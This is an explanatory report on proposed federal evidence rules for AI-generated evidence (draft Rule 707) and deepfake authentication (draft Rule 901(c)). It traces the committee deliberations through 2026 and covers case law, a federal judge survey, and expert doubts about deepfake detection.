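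The Justice Department's practical objections were stronger. Courts often set an early deadline for naming experts and a much later one for challenging evidence. A party who relied on Rule 707 might learn of a challenge only after the deadline for naming an expert who could answer it. The Department also worried about crime laboratories, which use the same tools in case after case. Even if a laboratory defeated a challenge, the next defendant could raise it again, and if the laboratory lost once, future defendants everywhere would try to use that loss against it.

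### The redraft of May 2026

Capra prepared three new versions. The first required an expert to establish reliability, and the third also required an expert whom the opponent could cross-examine at trial. The Evidence Committee preferred the second, which ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions. Furman sets out the five parts of that version.

Part (a) of the redraft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence." It still applies only if no expert presents the evidence and Rule 702 would govern the same evidence from a witness. The redraft also spells out Rule 702's four requirements, which the August draft only referred to.

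Part (b) ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances," the judge may rely on other proof, and the official note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Roth understood "provide" to mean that the expert would not always have to testify in person, since experts in *Daubert* hearings sometimes submit affidavits.

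Part (c) requires reasonable notice, early enough to give the opponent a fair chance to respond. This addresses part of the Justice Department's complaint about timing, although the rule sets no deadline. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be needed.

Part (d), which replaces the exemption for simple instruments, would exempt facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance on Google Maps. The Justice Department thought this exemption was too subjective to protect established technologies.

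Part (e) borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments." This should reassure lawyers who worried that their emails would be covered, but the definition may leave out some software that does an expert's work. Roth warned that the term "artificial intelligence" might exclude the programs that calculate blood alcohol. If it does, the output of a badly calibrated breath-test machine could still reach a jury under the authentication rules alone.

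The official note lists what judges should usually examine:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside evaluators can get access to it;
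- whether the opponent has received as much information about how and why the system works as a human expert would have to disclose.

The second item is the problem with the dark photograph in the burglary example. The fourth is more controversial. The Justice Department argued that an outside test is weak evidence of how a forensic tool performs in a particular laboratory, with its own staff and equipment. That is a good reason to require local tests in addition to independent ones, but not in place of them.

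Under the note, if nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

An article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, which Capra quotes, shows why the error rate alone may mislead. An image-recognition system had learned to identify horses by detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. It would have scored well on any test with pictures from the same collection, but failed to identify horses in pictures without the tag.

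Even under the redraft, a jury might see AI output without hearing from an expert, because the expert may appear only before the judge. The opponent could still challenge the output with reports, data or its own expert. The note suggests that judges consider telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### Why the rule has not moved forward

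On May 7, 2026, the Evidence Committee agreed that the redraft differed enough from the published text to need a new round of public comment. Instead of requesting comment then, members unanimously decided to have AI experts and practicing lawyers examine the redraft first, at the fall meeting. They wanted advice on how to define AI and how parties can prove that its conclusions are reliable. The Justice Department still preferred no Rule 707, while Owens maintained that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence.

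Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee declined to act on the rule at its meeting on June 3 and 4. The Evidence Committee had not asked it to act.

If the redraft had gone out for comment in August 2026, it could have taken effect on December 1, 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was now more than three years away, which on the usual rulemaking calendar means December 2029 at the earliest.

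## How should courts decide whether a recording is a deepfake?

A deepfake is material that someone fabricated or altered with generative AI and that a party presents as genuine. The party offering it may be lying or may believe it is real. Draft Rule 707 deals with AI output that a party openly presents as such, but in a deepfake dispute the parties disagree about whether AI was involved at all.

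### Photographs, recordings and file histories in the Commentary

The Commentary's table of contents does not mention deepfakes. To authenticate photographs, The Sedona Conference relies mainly on a witness who knows the scene and can testify that the picture shows it accurately. It regards automatic recordings as fairly easy to authenticate. Generative AI weakens authentication by witness, because a witness can truthfully say that a video shows her kitchen even if a forger has added the man standing in it.

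The Commentary also has a section on the limits of technology. It covers hashing, encryption, metadata and blockchain, which help establish a file's history but all leave gaps, and "anti-forensics," meaning techniques for hiding or falsifying digital traces. People can edit metadata, such as the time and place stored with a photograph. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file, but not that its content is true. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, can show that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since.

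Hash values have the same limit. If a forger makes a video on Monday, then hashes it, signs it and registers it on a blockchain on Tuesday, every later check will succeed because the file has not changed since Tuesday. To show that the video is genuine, someone has to explain how it was made and what happened to it before it was hashed.

### Two proposals for Rule 901(c)

Grimm and Grossman proposed a new Rule 901(c) for disputed recordings. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) quotes part of it. If the opponent showed that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the recording, the proponent would have to show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent. This test is stricter than Rule 403, which favors admission.

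The balancing test is awkward to apply to suspected deepfakes. A video of a confession is extremely valuable evidence if genuine and worthless if fake, so a judge must decide how likely it is to be genuine before weighing its value. The quoted wording does not specify how sure the judge must be.

The Evidence Committee's working draft has a similar first step, but its second step is about authenticity itself. In the version that Furman presented in May 2026, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication." If the opponent does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. (One sentence in Furman's report puts this second burden on the opponent, but the draft's text and its official note both put it on the proponent.)

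The draft also applies to items that are normally self-authenticating under Rule 902, so a party could not avoid it by offering a certificate. The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial unless the court orders otherwise. Under the official note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

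The draft covers only generative AI. A video altered with ordinary editing software would stay under the sufficiency standard, and a judge might have to work out which tool the forger used before knowing which standard applies. The committee wants advice on whether to cover all AI, but a broader rule would still leave out fakes made without AI.

### A video the judge thinks is probably fake

In a hypothetical case, a woman sues her former employer for age discrimination and offers a short phone video in which her manager appears to say that he wants younger staff. She testifies that she filmed it. The manager denies saying it and produces travel records indicating he was abroad on the date in the file's metadata. After hearing both, the judge estimates a 30 percent chance that the video is genuine.

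Today the judge may have to admit the video, because a reasonable jury could believe the woman and conclude that her phone had the wrong date. The sufficiency standard requires nothing more. Under the draft, the travel records would probably satisfy the first step, and the woman would then have to persuade the judge that the video is more likely than not genuine. If the judge thought there was a 30 percent chance that it was genuine, the judge would have to exclude it. At 55 percent, the judge would find it authentic, and the manager could still tell the jury that it was fake.

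The draft's stricter standard would also keep some genuine videos from the jury. If the judge's estimates are accurate, three in ten of the videos rated 30 percent likely to be genuine are genuine. Excluding such a video could end the case for a plaintiff with no other proof.

The draft also leaves open whether the manager's sworn denial would be enough at the first step if he had no travel records. The official note rules out only a "broad claim" that something is a deepfake. A jury could reasonably believe the manager, so his testimony seems to fit the draft's wording. But if a denial is enough, anyone willing to lie under oath could force the proponent to the second step. If it is not, an honest person with no technical evidence may never get past the first step.

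Capra has since proposed adding examples to the note. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, his memo of September 15 lists eight kinds of fact that could support the opponent's case:

- missing or odd metadata;
- inconsistent timestamps;
- unexplained edits or compression marks;
- a missing original file when the party offers only a derivative;
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper;
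- glitches in the sound or its synchronization;
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools;
- independent evidence that contradicts the item.

Brinsa, a consultant, points out that at most two of these are things a person could see or hear in the recording.

### How judges handle these claims now

Judges have reached very different results under the existing rules. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court voted 4–3 to reject videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority gave this no weight because most fabricated videos borrow real details. It also noted that a person who had held the videos was good with technology. Judge Singas, dissenting, called this guesswork and quoted the federal draft as a better approach. In a memo in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book for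 May, Capra takes the case as a sign that some courts could use a rule like 901(c).

The draft might not have changed the result, though, because a skilled person having custody of the file is similar to two of the facts on Capra's later list.

In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court did roughly what the draft would require. The defendant in a sex abuse case said that a video of the crime might be a deepfake but offered no evidence, and the court upheld the decision to admit the video. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a casino claimed that someone had inserted speech into footage of him, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. A police systems administrator and a forensic analyst hired by the casino's owner vouched for the files. The judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration.

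Capra's best example of a gap in the law is *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement. The defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake of his voice. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew his voice identified it. As Capra says, a cloned voice is designed to fool such a witness. But his summary doesn't show that the call was fake, or that the defendant had evidence that would have satisfied the draft's first step.

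### How common are deepfakes in court?

At the Evidence Committee's request, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges about deepfakes. In January 2026 it invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialized courts, to take part. The survey defined a deepfake as a realistic but inauthentic image, video or audio recording made with AI. After about two weeks, 931 judges had responded, 45 percent of those invited.

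Fifteen judges said that a party in one of their cases had challenged an item of evidence as a deepfake. In 2024 and 2025, ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges in this group, nine had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

Even this small number may include disputes that were not about deepfakes. The researchers could trace only four cases. One was about a zoomed-in clip, which is not a deepfake. In another, the expert's report arrived too late for the court to consider. The docket for a third contained no dispute over evidence.

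But the survey counted only challenges, so it missed any deepfake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which hear most family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who told Law.com that such cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images. More than half of the federal judges did not respond, and those who did may not be typical.

In the fourth and most troubling case, an informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the details emerged in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. Either way, draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply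 to grand juries.

The clearest documented deepfake comes from *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California state court case in which the plaintiffs offered two videos of a supposed witness. The judge compared them with another video of the real person and found that the accent, gestures and facial expressions differed and that the mouth movements did not match the words. The judge dismissed the lawsuit as a penalty.

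That fake was easy to catch. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin, 2026) attributes this to obsolete technology. The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The case shows that parties do submit deepfakes, but not how many better ones have gone unnoticed.

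### Can anyone tell?

The Evidence Committee put this question to a panel of experts at its meeting in October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa, who reports both remarks, notes that the two have worked on systems for labeling AI media. They know the subject well, but their companies may also prefer that courts rely on labels. Anderson conceded that each company has its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable.

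Brinsa's account mentions no such connection to labeling for Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics specialist who was also on the panel. He too now doubts his own ability to spot fakes, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). Jurors are unlikely to do better. The law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang and Justin Sevier, with Gino Cerrone, question whether the system can depend on human judgment at all. In a paper introduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they write that the rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least recognize when they can't.

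Detection software is not a safe substitute. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* warns that detection tools can give different results when run repeatedly on the same file and often fall behind new generative models. An article that Capra quotes in his April memo recommends examining a file's metadata and raw data instead, because other experts can more easily reproduce the results. That is sensible, but a careful forger can falsify metadata too. A judge will usually learn more from where the file came from, who has held it, and whether it fits the other evidence.

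### Who can afford the proof?

Investigating a file's history costs money. Mitchell points out that litigation is already slow and costly, and that even a false deepfake claim adds the expense of validating the recording. In *DeMissie*, the casino's owner could pay a forensic analyst, while the plaintiff had only his own belief that the footage was wrong. Eight judges in the survey described what they had required from a challenger, and two of them said they had wanted expert evidence.

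The draft's second step could put the same pressure on an honest proponent. Suppose the woman in the discrimination case has lost her phone, along with the original video, and has only a copy she once sent to a friend. The messaging app may have removed the metadata. Her genuine video would show at least two of the warning signs on Capra's list, and her testimony would ordinarily not be enough to authenticate it. A judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, but in most civil cases the parties have to pay. Brinsa expects the advantage to go to whoever holds the records of how a file was created, and that will often be a company or a police department.

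### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

As convincing fakes become easier to make, real recordings become easier to deny, an effect lawyers call the "liar's dividend." The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defense attorneys have begun to use a "deepfake defense." In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Farid said a lawyer could claim that someone had tampered with genuine police body camera footage, and might persuade jurors in places where people distrust the police.

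The first step of draft Rule 901(c) would save the party offering a recording from having to disprove a baseless deepfake claim before the judge, but it would not by itself stop a lawyer from making that claim to the jury. The official note relies on judges' existing powers to prevent that. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge threw out a judgment for the defense after its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured."

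Judges do not always use these powers. The defendant in *Amyda* argued to the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a judge refused to let the defendant inspect wiretap equipment but said he could still tell the jury that the recordings were fabricated. A clear instruction from the judge that lawyers need evidence for such a claim would help, even without a new rule.

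The Canadian Judicial Council has issued similar guidance under existing law. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), judges should not accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists, but they should not dismiss the claim without considering it either. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated body camera footage.

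### Should the rulemakers wait?

Furman said the committee was waiting mainly because of the lack of cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Of the 15 judges who had faced a deepfake challenge, ten agreed with her and opposed amending the rules, while five were in favor.

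Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, criticized the delay, saying in 2024 that it would leave judges without help for at least three to five years. She would go further than the draft and have judges, rather than juries, decide whether evidence is authentic, because early studies suggest that jurors can't detect deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario has draft civil rules covering deepfakes and expected to release the text in November.

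The two steps of the federal draft differ in urgency. Many judges would apply the first without a rule. Of the 905 judges who had not faced a challenge and answered the question, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing. But nine of the 17 who described actual experience had not required one, so a written rule would still make practice more consistent. The second step would change the law, but it matters only when the opponent has good evidence of fabrication, which has been true in hardly any reported federal case so far.

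The committee's compromise is to perfect a draft and keep it in reserve so that it is "ready to go without delay." That would save drafting time, but the draft would still need public comment and several layers of approval, which normally take more than two years after publication. Publishing it sooner would not have committed anyone to adopting it. Furman made the same point about Rule 707, which the committee released partly to find out whether any rule was necessary.

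### The October 2026 meeting

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the meeting's purpose as deciding whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Besides Anderson, Norder and Farid, the deepfake panel included V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a digital forensics expert witness, and a litigation support specialist from the federal defender system.

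Brinsa's account, published five days later, mentions no vote on either draft and describes Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It cited worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. That suggests both drafts are losing support, but the article does not say that the committee has abandoned them. On the usual calendar, neither draft could now go out for public comment before August 2027.
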